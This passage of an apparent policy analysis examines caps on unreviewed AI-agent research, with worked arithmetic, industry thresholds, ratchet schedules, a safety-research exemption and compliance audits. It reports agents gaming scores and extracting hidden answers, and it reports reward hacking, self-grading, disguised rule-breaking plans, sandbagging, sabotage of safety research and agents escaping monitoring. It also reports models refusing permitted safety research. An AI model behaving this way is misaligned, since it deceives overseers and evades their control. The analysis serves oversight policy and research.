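Larkfield's people do or review 6,000 of its 10,000 tasks. If that number stayed the same, a 20% cap would limit the laboratory to 6,000/0.8 = 7,500 tasks, 1,500 of them unreviewed. It could comply by dropping 2,500 of the tasks that nobody reviews now. To keep all 10,000, its people would have to do or review 8,000, a third more than they do today.

| Cap | Most tasks Larkfield can complete if people review 6,000 | Tasks people must review to keep 10,000 |
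|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 6,666 | 9,000 |
| 20% | 7,500 | 8,000 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 60,000 | 1,000 |

Each percentage point added to the cap allows more additional tasks when the cap is already high. Raising it from 10% to 20% allows Larkfield about 830 more tasks, while raising it from 80% to 90% allows 30,000 more.

Agents can increase output much faster than people can increase the number of tasks they review. If Larkfield's output grew to 100,000 tasks a month and people still reviewed 6,000, the autonomous share would be 94%. A 20% cap would require people to review 80,000 of those tasks.

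A percentage cap therefore limits total output only while review capacity is limited. If better software let the same staff review 12,000 tasks just as thoroughly, the 20% cap would allow 15,000 tasks. It would also allow 15,000 if the staff reached 12,000 by skimming, unless the regulator enforced a standard of review.

### Choosing the first number

The quickest way to set a cap is to freeze the share at its present level, but the resulting limit depends heavily on the date. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose so fast between February and August that two regulators who froze it six months apart would have set very different limits. Announcing the baseline date in advance would also give companies a reason to automate as much as possible before then.

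Freezing each company at its own share would reward those that reviewed least. Larkfield would get a 40% cap, while a competitor that reviewed nine tasks in ten would get 10%. A single industry-wide cap would avoid this, but the regulator would need some other reason for choosing the number.

A second method bases the cap on how much work people can review. The regulator also needs to know how much faulty unreviewed work the laboratory can tolerate. If the cap were simply the unreviewed share of tasks, c = 1 − R/T, Larkfield would get 40% again, and its cap would loosen to 70% if its people reviewed only 3,000 of the 10,000 tasks.

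Suppose inspectors re-examine a random sample of Larkfield's unreviewed tasks and find a serious fault in one of every 100. If Larkfield's staff can trace and repair 15 such faults a month, the laboratory can leave 15/0.01 = 1,500 tasks unreviewed each month. People review another 6,000, so the unreviewed share is 1,500/7,500, or 20%.

This calculation gives a reason for the number, but it has to be repeated as conditions change. If Larkfield's staff reviewed twice as much, the 20% cap would allow 3,000 unreviewed tasks and about 30 serious faults a month, twice what they can repair. Some faults are also too expensive to repair. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that gets into a trained model may be undetectable, and that fixing it means retraining the model. Work that feeds directly into training should therefore have its own, lower limit.

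The remaining method ties the cap to how capable AI has become or how much it is speeding up research. Several companies already have such thresholds.

### Thresholds for automated research

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) set the danger level at AI that could triple the pace of software progress, meaning progress that comes from better methods without more computing power. A laboratory that had been halving the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months would then halve it every four months. In a year, the requirement would fall eightfold instead of twofold.

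Davidson thinks such an acceleration would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. This roughly links a share of research tasks to a speed of progress, but the share measures what AI *can* do, and people might still review all of the AI's work.

Davidson wants developers to act before the pace triples. They should pause if they make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause, unless they have strong protections. These include security that can keep out a well-resourced state, monitoring that stops AI from corrupting its successors, and approval by an outside body for high-stakes decisions. Because acceleration might come too suddenly for this test, Davidson says developers should also pause if AI can do enough research tasks by itself that a threefold acceleration might soon follow.

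Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers.

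Anthropic's assessment changed within months. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold, and in August it estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

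On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic did not name those models in the filing or give the acceleration it expected.

Meeting the threshold does not limit how much research Anthropic automates. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Zinner describes a plan to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

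Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. AI self-improvement becomes Critical if, among other things, new generations of models arrive five times as fast for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress as it used to make in 20 months before it could confirm the speedup. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that the company certifies itself. Outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but none tested it for self-improvement.

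Google DeepMind has separate critical levels for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. According to FutureSearch, the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

None of these thresholds sets a maximum share. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed values that would trigger limits. If the share of research that Claude leads rose from 26% to 60%, the increase alone would not require Anthropic to slow down.

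A regulator could tie the cap to the pace of AI progress, lowering it to 10% when AI has doubled that pace and to 5% when AI has tripled it. No research supports those percentages, so choosing them would be a judgement about how much caution the danger warrants. IFP wants government guidelines to include "if-then" commitments of this type and to specify how much human oversight automated research needs. As of August, the government and the companies had not agreed on any such guidelines.

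Acceleration is hard to measure precisely enough to decide when these reductions apply. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic. Neither reduction would apply at 1.3, and both would at 3. A rule would have to state which estimate to use, and the regulator would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version.

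The measurements also lag, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic has acknowledged that it once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A threshold based on forecasts can trigger sooner, but outsiders cannot check forecasts that a company keeps secret.

AI Futures Project suggests a different milestone for aggressive limits, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates of when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time everyone agrees that this one has, and they recommend trying out moderate limits now.

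Companies can also revise their own thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes. Some revisions, such as the April clarification, were improvements, but a legal cap would need a rule about who may change its level and on what evidence.

### Ways to move the cap

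A fixed cap would require people to review more and more work as agents did more of the research. IFP cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Under a 20% cap, people would still have to do or review 80% of tasks, and there would probably be far more tasks in total. A regulator might therefore want a ratchet, a rule that moves the cap in steps.

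The easiest way to loosen the cap is by date, for example from 10% to 20% after one year and to 30% after two. Companies can plan around the schedule, and nobody has to measure anything to decide when to loosen the cap. However, review may not have improved by the scheduled dates. AI Futures Project found that even a constant limit on computing power for research gains most of its extra time early, at relatively low levels of capability. The group would prefer to slow down later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A cap that loosened by date would be weakest in that later period.

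A regulator could instead loosen the cap when there is evidence of good oversight. AI Futures Project proposes something similar for the minimum share of computing power that companies would devote to published safety research. The share would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. It would rise to perhaps 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without too much progress in capabilities. A cap on autonomous research could likewise start low enough that the damage would be bearable if review turned out to be much worse than it looked.

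The cap could tighten automatically after an incident, much as a failed comprehension audit would stop the affected work. But that would give companies a reason not to report incidents. According to IFP, the California and New York transparency laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken out and attacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

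The cap could also fall as models get measurably better at AI research. AI Futures Project would adjust its limits using a combined benchmark score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some tests kept private. Companies might train their models to underperform on these tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on research tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

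### The ratchet effect

Adjusting a limit in response to companies' behaviour can change that behaviour. Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect, which Martin Weitzman analysed in a 1980 paper on factories whose future targets depend on their present output. If a factory beats this year's target, the planners raise next year's, so the manager has a reason to hold back production.

In Weitzman's model, the manager earns a bonus b for each unit above the target, and each such unit raises the next target by a fraction λ. If r is the rate at which the manager discounts future income, an extra unit is worth only

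b / (1 + λ/r)

If half of any surplus is added to the next target (λ = 0.5) and r is 10%, the extra unit is worth a sixth of the bonus.

The same problem would arise if a regulator reset Larkfield's cap each year to the share it had just achieved. Reviewing another 1,000 tasks would lower the laboratory's share from 40% to 30%, but it would also lower next year's cap to 30%, so Larkfield would do better to leave those tasks unreviewed. If the regulator instead based the cap on how many tasks people could review, the laboratory might make reviewing look slower than it was.

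One remedy is to publish the tests in advance and keep them the same however well a company does. If reviewers need to catch 80% of planted faults, a team that catches 95% should not face a 95% standard the next year. The regulator could also base changes on results from the whole industry, which no single company controls. But with fixed tests the regulator makes less use of what it learns, and industry averages can penalise a careful company for its competitors' failures.

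### A worked schedule

The schedule below caps the share of tasks that AI agents do autonomously. Loosening the cap requires evidence, but tightening is automatic. The numbers are illustrative. If more than one row applies, the lowest cap counts.

| Event | Test | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Inspectors have checked the company's task and review records | 20% |
| Good oversight | Over six months, reviewers catch at least 80% of planted faults, inspectors find no serious fault in 400 randomly chosen unreviewed tasks, and no serious incident occurs | Up 5 points, to 40% at most |
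| Serious incident | Unreviewed work by agents causes serious harm or disables a safeguard, or the company fails to report an incident within 72 hours | 10%, until outside investigators confirm that the company has fixed the cause |
| Acceleration | Outside evaluators' central estimate is that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress | 10% |
| Greater acceleration | The same estimate is at least threefold | 5% |

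The sample size of 400 is based on the number of faults Larkfield can repair, which is 15. Under a 25% cap it could leave 2,000 tasks unreviewed, and 15 faults in 2,000 tasks is a rate of 0.75%. At that rate, the chance of finding no faults in a sample of 400 is about 5%, so a laboratory with a higher rate would seldom pass. The test is strict, since even a laboratory with one serious fault in every 400 tasks would pass only about 37% of the time. Raising the cap again, to 30%, would require a sample of about 510, because the same limit of 15 faults would apply to more unreviewed work.

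Suppose Larkfield starts in January and its people review 6,000 tasks a month throughout the year. At first, it can complete 7,500 tasks a month. In July it passes the oversight tests, and the monthly limit rises to 8,000 tasks. In September an agent's unreviewed change switches off part of the system that monitors other agents, so the cap drops to 10%, which allows 6,666 tasks a month. By November the laboratory has fixed the cause, but the cap stays at 10% because evaluators now estimate that AI has more than doubled the laboratory's pace of progress.

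If the cap applies to a three-month average, the average should restart each time the cap is lowered. Otherwise, work that Larkfield lawfully left unreviewed in August would count against the new, lower cap in October.

The acceleration test would affect Anthropic immediately. If the regulator counted METR's central estimate as a doubling, the company's cap would start at 10%. Based on its August figures, staff would need to have properly examined at least 62% of the research that Claude led, compared with 23% under a 20% cap.

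## Whether to exempt safety research

A cap on all AI research also limits research meant to make AI safer. If Larkfield's agents look for ways to stop a model from deceiving its users, and the laboratory builds on their experiments without anyone examining them first, those experiments count towards the cap just as work on a more capable model would. A regulator could exempt safety research, which would let agents do any amount of it without human review.

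### The case for an exemption

If capabilities research speeds up and safety research does not, companies will build systems more powerful than they know how to control. Anthropic gives this as its reason for automating alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make models behave as their developers intend. Automation may be the only way to do enough of it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Agents are also cheaper than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) spent about $4 an hour running each agent's model and paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

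A uniform cap could widen the gap between safety and capabilities research. A company allowed to leave only 20% of its tasks unreviewed will probably use that allowance on capabilities, where it earns the most. A uniform cap would also restrict automated safety research, one of the uses IFP wants to redirect resources to.

An exemption helps only if agents can do the safety research that is falling behind. Chan and colleagues think safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. A model that gets better at mathematics scores higher on mathematics tests, but higher scores on honesty tests may just mean that the model has become better at hiding its lies. They want companies to track the automation of safety and capabilities research separately, which would show whether safety is lagging.

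### What agents have achieved

In Anthropic's April project, people set only the direction and agents closed 97% of the performance gap, a strong result on a narrow problem. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 tried to train a model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, using labels from another model an eighth of its size. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings on a forum and sent its predictions to a server for scoring.

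The directions were loosely worded, but when Wen and colleagues left them out, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made slower progress.

The methods transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues tried two of them on mathematics and coding problems that the agents had not worked on. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which could have been noise, though they suspect that a better implementation would have done more. The 97% is probably too high, because the agents could make unlimited submissions to the test that produced it.

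Chen and colleagues designed their August study to be harder to game. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team had up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure but never the test questions, and they did not know about a further benchmark.

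On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the failures for which people had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

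One part of the study comes close to what supporters of an exemption have in mind, which is an AI system helping to align its more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the audit covered only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for it.

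Work on this scale would quickly use up a cap. The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods. An AI monitor had to approve each method's code before it ran, but AI review does not count as human review. If Larkfield added 1,601 such tasks in a month and no person examined them, its autonomous share would rise from 40% to 48% (5,601 of 11,601 tasks).

### How often agents game the measure

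In both projects, some agents raised their scores without doing the research. In April, agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, which let them ignore the weak supervisor. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction for one question, resubmitting everything else unchanged and seeing whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues found four kinds of gaming, none of which they had predicted. When they patched the system, the agents found new ways to game it.

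In August, Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to search the records of all 1,601 attempts, and it confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a method that the study reported. Agents that tried harder to avoid detection might have got further, and Chen and colleagues warn that future agents could.

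The low rate may also depend on the type of task. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models 38 research tasks that were not specifically about safety, and neither asked nor allowed them to cheat. The models gamed the evaluation 2.9% of the time on narrow tasks, such as writing fast code for a specified job, and 30.5% of the time on open-ended research tasks. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and graded itself.

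The August study used benchmarks that the agents could not alter. An exemption for all safety research would also cover open-ended projects in which an agent chooses the question, designs the test and reports the result.

### Safety research without a reliable score

Many questions in safety research have no fixed benchmark. A developer cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge what that evidence implies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that automated alignment research could convince a company that a dangerous model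 is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

This could happen if the company overestimates the strength of its combined evidence. Suppose it runs three tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If agents built on the same model designed all three and the tests share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared blind spots to be a worse problem among agents than among people, because the agents share weights and training data.

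They also expect agents' mistakes to be harder to spot. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the ones they don't. Agents may also make errors that no human researcher would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes like these, but a company that wrongly concludes a model is safe may learn of the error only after deploying it.

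Deliberate sabotage would do more damage in safety research than elsewhere. A misaligned agent that designs the tests or training data meant to catch misalignment can hide its own faults and pass them on to its successor, whereas it gains little by breaking a file converter. Full exemption would remove the limit on unreviewed safety work.

There is some evidence against the sabotage worry. The UK AI Security Institute simulated a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it opportunities to spoil safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no sabotage by any of the four models tested, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude. Two of the Claude models often refused to help, for example with research that would reduce models' autonomy. Refusals are easier to notice than sabotage, but they could still leave some kinds of safety research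 undone.

Souly and colleagues caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and some of the models suspected that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised this possibility in about a quarter of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and in over a third when it reasoned. The tests also took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People might well miss sabotage of safety research if it did happen. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

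### Research that serves both ends

Honest and competent safety research can still make models more capable. For example, a way to train a strong model on a weak model's labels would help with any skill for which good labels are scarce. The agents in the August study proposed a training method, tried it and kept whatever raised the score, and they could have done the same with a capabilities benchmark. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well agents can train models to score higher on such benchmarks. One agent cheated there too, on a test of tool use, with three of the four models it trained.

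AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities. A regulator who had to judge each project's purpose would face honest disagreements as well as false labels, and would always know less about the research than the company doing it.

The project's plan to set minimum shares of computing power for safety research would count any research, whatever its purpose, if the company published the code and results. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. A company could also meet the minimum by donating computing power to outside safety organisations.

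Companies could still withhold code that regulators had exempted in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and could ask independent auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that companies published any progress in capabilities.

Requiring publication has drawbacks for safety research too. Researchers might leave a company's latest code and algorithms out of their experiments to avoid having to reveal them, which might make the results less relevant to the models that matter most. AI Futures Project would therefore adjust the publication rules while the minimum was still about 5% of computing power, before raising it to perhaps 25%.

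The project considers another approach about as good. Auditors would check that the research really concerned safety and estimate how much any insights into capabilities would help the company's main models. The government would then set the minimum according to the size of that benefit. Companies could keep their research secret, but auditors would have to judge its purpose, which requiring publication avoids.

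### How much safety research leaks into capabilities

Let k be the share of computing power that a company spends on capabilities research, and let S be the share it spends on safety research. If a fraction ℓ of the safety research advances capabilities as much as direct spending would, the effective share spent on capabilities is

k + ℓ × S

AI Futures Project sets k at 5% and S at 25% in its model. It also assumes, without measuring it, that safety research advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them would. That makes ℓ one fifth (5% / 25%) and the effective share 10%, twice the nominal 5%. If half of the safety research leaked instead, the effective share would be 17.5%, or 3.5 times the nominal share.

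The starting level of 5% can tolerate a much worse leak. Even if all of it went to capabilities, it would add five percentage points, the same as if one fifth leaked at a level of 25%.

Publication gives a company less reason to label capabilities research as safety research, but it also lets every competitor use any safety findings that advance capabilities. Suppose three companies of equal size each spend 25% of their computing power on published safety research, and one fifth of that work also advances capabilities. If none of their findings overlap and each company can use all of them, each gains the equivalent of 15% of its computing power in capabilities research, instead of the 5% from its own work. The project's figure would then be too low unless it already includes what companies learn from one another.

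A cap on autonomous research could adopt the publication test and exempt safety tasks whose code and results a company publishes. That would discourage companies from falsely labeling work as safety research. However, it would not ensure that anyone had examined the work before it was used, since a company can publish a faulty dataset and use it in a training run the same day. Outsiders might find the fault later, but few people would work through 1,601 methods.

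### Removing exempt tasks from the count

An exemption also changes the arithmetic of the cap. Suppose Larkfield labels 2,500 of its 4,000 unreviewed tasks as safety research. If the regulator removes them from both the numerator and the denominator, the autonomous share is

(4,000 − 2,500) / (10,000 − 2,500) = 1,500/7,500 = 20%

If the regulator removes them from the numerator alone, the share is 1,500/10,000, or 15%. Larkfield meets a 20% cap either way, but in the second case it has room for more unreviewed capabilities research. The exempt tasks stay in the total, where they count as if people had reviewed them. With R tasks that people do or review and E exempt tasks, the laboratory may leave

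[c / (1 − c)] × (R + E)

other tasks unreviewed. Under a 20% cap, that is 0.25 × (6,000 + 2,500) = 2,125 tasks, compared with 1,500 if the exempt tasks leave both sides. Every four unreviewed safety tasks would entitle Larkfield to one more unreviewed task of any other kind, so the exemption would help capabilities research as well.

Removing the 2,500 tasks from both the numerator and the denominator is still slightly generous to Larkfield. Suppose people do or review another 500 safety tasks. If these stay in the denominator, they lower the measured autonomous share of Larkfield's other research. Removing all 3,000 safety tasks gives 1,500/7,000, or 21%, which is over the cap. An exemption should therefore remove all safety research from the calculation, whether or not it was reviewed.

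### Five possible rules

The table compares five rules, using a general cap of 20%. For illustration, the separate cap on safety research is set at 50% and the stricter cap on safety-critical tasks at 5%. Safety-critical tasks are the 1,000 consequential ones that affect training, safety tests or the monitoring of agents. Larkfield leaves 100 of them unreviewed. In the row on published work, Larkfield publishes 1,000 of its 2,500 unreviewed safety tasks. The second column shows how many more tasks people would have to review for the laboratory to keep all 10,000.

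| Rule | Extra tasks to review | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 2,000 | No need to define safety research | Safety competes with capabilities for the allowance |
| Full exemption | 100 | Unlimited automated safety research | Strongest reason to relabel work; no review of agents' safety tests |
| Separate, higher cap for safety research | 1,100 | More room for safety research, with some review | Regulators must still judge purpose |
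| Exemption for published work | 1,200 | Less reason to relabel work; outsiders can check it | Review may come too late; competitors share what leaks |
| Stricter cap on safety-critical tasks, 20% on the rest | 2,150 | Puts review where an error or sabotage does most harm | Slows some of the most urgent safety research |

Full exemption depends most on the claim that agents do safety research well without supervision. The evidence supports this for well-defined failures with hidden tests, but it is much weaker for open-ended research, and nobody has shown that agents can reliably judge whether a new model is safe. A regulator who wanted more safety research but still wanted people to review the most sensitive work could set a higher cap for safety research and a lower one for safety-critical tasks, with the lower cap applying to tasks that fall under both. Larkfield's agents could then, with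 little supervision, try hundreds of ways to make a model more honest, but a person would have to examine nearly every change to the test used to decide whether any of them had worked.

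## Applying the cap and checking compliance

A company could adopt any of these rules without waiting for a law, much as Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait before using a new model for research. But only the company's own policy and reputation would bind it to the cap, so managers who set it at 20% in March could raise it to 40% in April.

How much a company loses by obeying a cap depends on its competitors. A 20% cap limits Larkfield to 7,500 tasks a month. A competitor with the same review capacity and no cap might complete 10,000 now and 100,000 once its agents improve. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step of automation speeds research up more than the last, so a company gives up more by holding back as automation advances. They add that AI companies expect an early lead could become a lasting one once models help build their successors. A company that believes this will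 be most tempted to drop its cap when automation is nearly complete.

### Agreements between companies

If the leading companies all adopted the same cap, none would fall behind the others by obeying it, but each would need to know that the rest were complying. AI Futures Project compares a similar arrangement, based on risk assessments that every company trusts, to a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players can ease off step by step. It considers this very fragile, because one defector could set everyone racing again. Companies have at least accepted outside checks in principle. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

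An agreement among AI companies to adopt a cap could be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. A cap restricts output whenever review capacity is short. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). A signed cap would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements.

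Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might clarify which safety information companies can share, but it would protect them less than a law. A company that obeys a statute, or adopts a cap on its own, makes no agreement with its competitors.

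### National law and foreign competitors

A national law could back the cap with penalties and bind every company above a certain size. In August 2026, the advocacy organisation Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan does not propose a cap, but its definition of a covered developer would suit one. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Companies just below the thresholds would not be covered, and better algorithms would let them do more with the same computing power, so ARI wants the regulator to revise the computing threshold regularly.

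AI Futures Project thinks creating an agency with the power to compel audits might require an act of Congress. It also points out that a limit on computing power applies equally to all frontier companies, so a government would find it harder to use against a company it dislikes than a rule based on risk judgements. A cap on unreviewed research has only part of this advantage. The percentage would be the same for every company, but officials would still have to judge whether a review was real.

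The law would not bind companies abroad, and the usual objection is that China would overtake a country that adopted it. AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow Chinese companies too, because much of their progress comes from American work. Those companies train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use algorithms that Americans discovered. The project estimates that the United States leads by about four to eight months, but that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. American companies also cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so if they raced ahead, China might soon have the same capabilities.

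This reply is persuasive only to the extent that the cap slows the leading models. If Larkfield found a way to review faster and kept its old pace, foreign companies would have as much to copy as before. They would also depend less on copying as their own agents took over more research. The reply is weaker still for competition between American companies, since Google and OpenAI do their own research and would not slow down just because Anthropic did.

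Countries could adopt the cap together. AI Futures Project estimates that domestic limits alone would gain at most about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. A country that complied while another cheated could lose its lead, so each would comply only as long as it believed the others were complying. Governments can interfere with equipment in data centres on their own territory, so the project wants hardware checks such as network taps, which monitor the traffic between chips. A tap could help show that a data centre was serving customers instead of training a model, but not that an engineer in another country had read an experiment before approving it. This makes a cap on unreviewed research harder to verify across borders than a limit on computing power.

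### Checking the numerator and the denominator

An auditor has to check both A, the research that agents did without review, and T, all the research. A company can look compliant by understating A or by padding T.

A compliance check naturally starts with activity logs. If they record which agent started each job and who opened the results, they give an upper limit on A for the logged work. They also give most of T, apart from human work that leaves no trace. But both totals omit unlogged work. If Larkfield logs 7,500 tasks, 1,500 of them unreviewed, and its agents do another 500 unreviewed tasks outside the system, the logged share is 20% but the true share is 2,000/8,000, or 25%. Such gaps are plausible. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors its agents in "most" settings, that some of those agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges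 simple ways to switch monitoring off.

**Accounts of computing power** can show how much work might be missing from the logs. Suppose Larkfield's research chips could have run for 1,000,000 hours in a month and its job logs account for 950,000. Agents allocated 8% of the logged hours, or 76,000. The chips may have been idle for the other 50,000 hours. If those hours were all unreviewed agent work instead, the agents' share would be 126,000 of 1,000,000 hours, or 12.6%, which is still under a 20% cap. This check gives a firm denominator for a cap measured in computing power, as long as the auditor knows about every chip the company owns or rents. It doesn't count tasks or show whether anyone reviewed a job.

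Better technology could make these accounts harder to falsify. The AI Futures Project suggests secure chip features that certify which software is running, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its computing without revealing the underlying data. In the IFP report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want government and industry to develop verification tools together and build a fully verifiable data centre. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for a domestic rule without such tools.

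**Sampling tasks** is the most direct way to estimate the autonomous share. The auditor picks tasks at random and checks whether an agent did most of the work and whether a person examined it in time. To measure a share near c to within m, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), where n₀ = 1.96² × c(1 − c)/m²

and N is the total number of tasks. For Larkfield, with 7,500 tasks and a 20% cap, that means about 1,300 tasks for a margin of two percentage points and 3,400 for a margin of one. At half an hour per task, the smaller sample would take about 640 hours. A result of 21% would still leave it unclear whether Larkfield had broken the rule, so the law would have to specify who gets the benefit of the doubt.

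An auditor who samples only from the company's own list of tasks cannot find work the company left off it. The auditor should therefore also choose merged code and finished training jobs at random and check whether they are on the list. If one in 20 is missing, T is incomplete, and the auditor needs to find out whether anyone reviewed the missing work.

**Resident outside auditors** can check whether the records match practice. They can watch a review, plant faults, run comprehension audits and question a team that describes 1,000 small scripts as 1,000 research tasks. They help most with A, because they can identify approvals that shouldn't count as review. ARI wants a standing government team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private auditors could join later, once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. Companies would pay them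 through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could get more than a set share of its revenue from one company.

The AI Futures Project suggests that AI systems could help with audits, since a company can protect its secrets by wiping the systems' memories afterwards. Using AI would make it cheaper to search millions of records, but an AI auditor might share blind spots with the agents it checked.

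**Staff interviews and whistleblowers** can expose a hidden cluster of chips or a manager who tells people to approve everything. They rarely yield a percentage, because few employees see the company's totals. AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company divides its computing power, provided the penalties were harsh. Verifying that people review code would be harder, because an engineer who approves it unread may be the only one who knows and has little reason to say so, whereas many people would know if a company had diverted a third of its chips. ARI would protect whistleblowers by statute and let their reports trigger a special examination.

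### What companies would have to disclose

ARI's plan comes closest to a reporting system for a cap. Each covered developer would have to file a confidential quarterly report on the automation of its AI research and notify the government within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modelled this on the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress would set four broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would work out the detailed measures.

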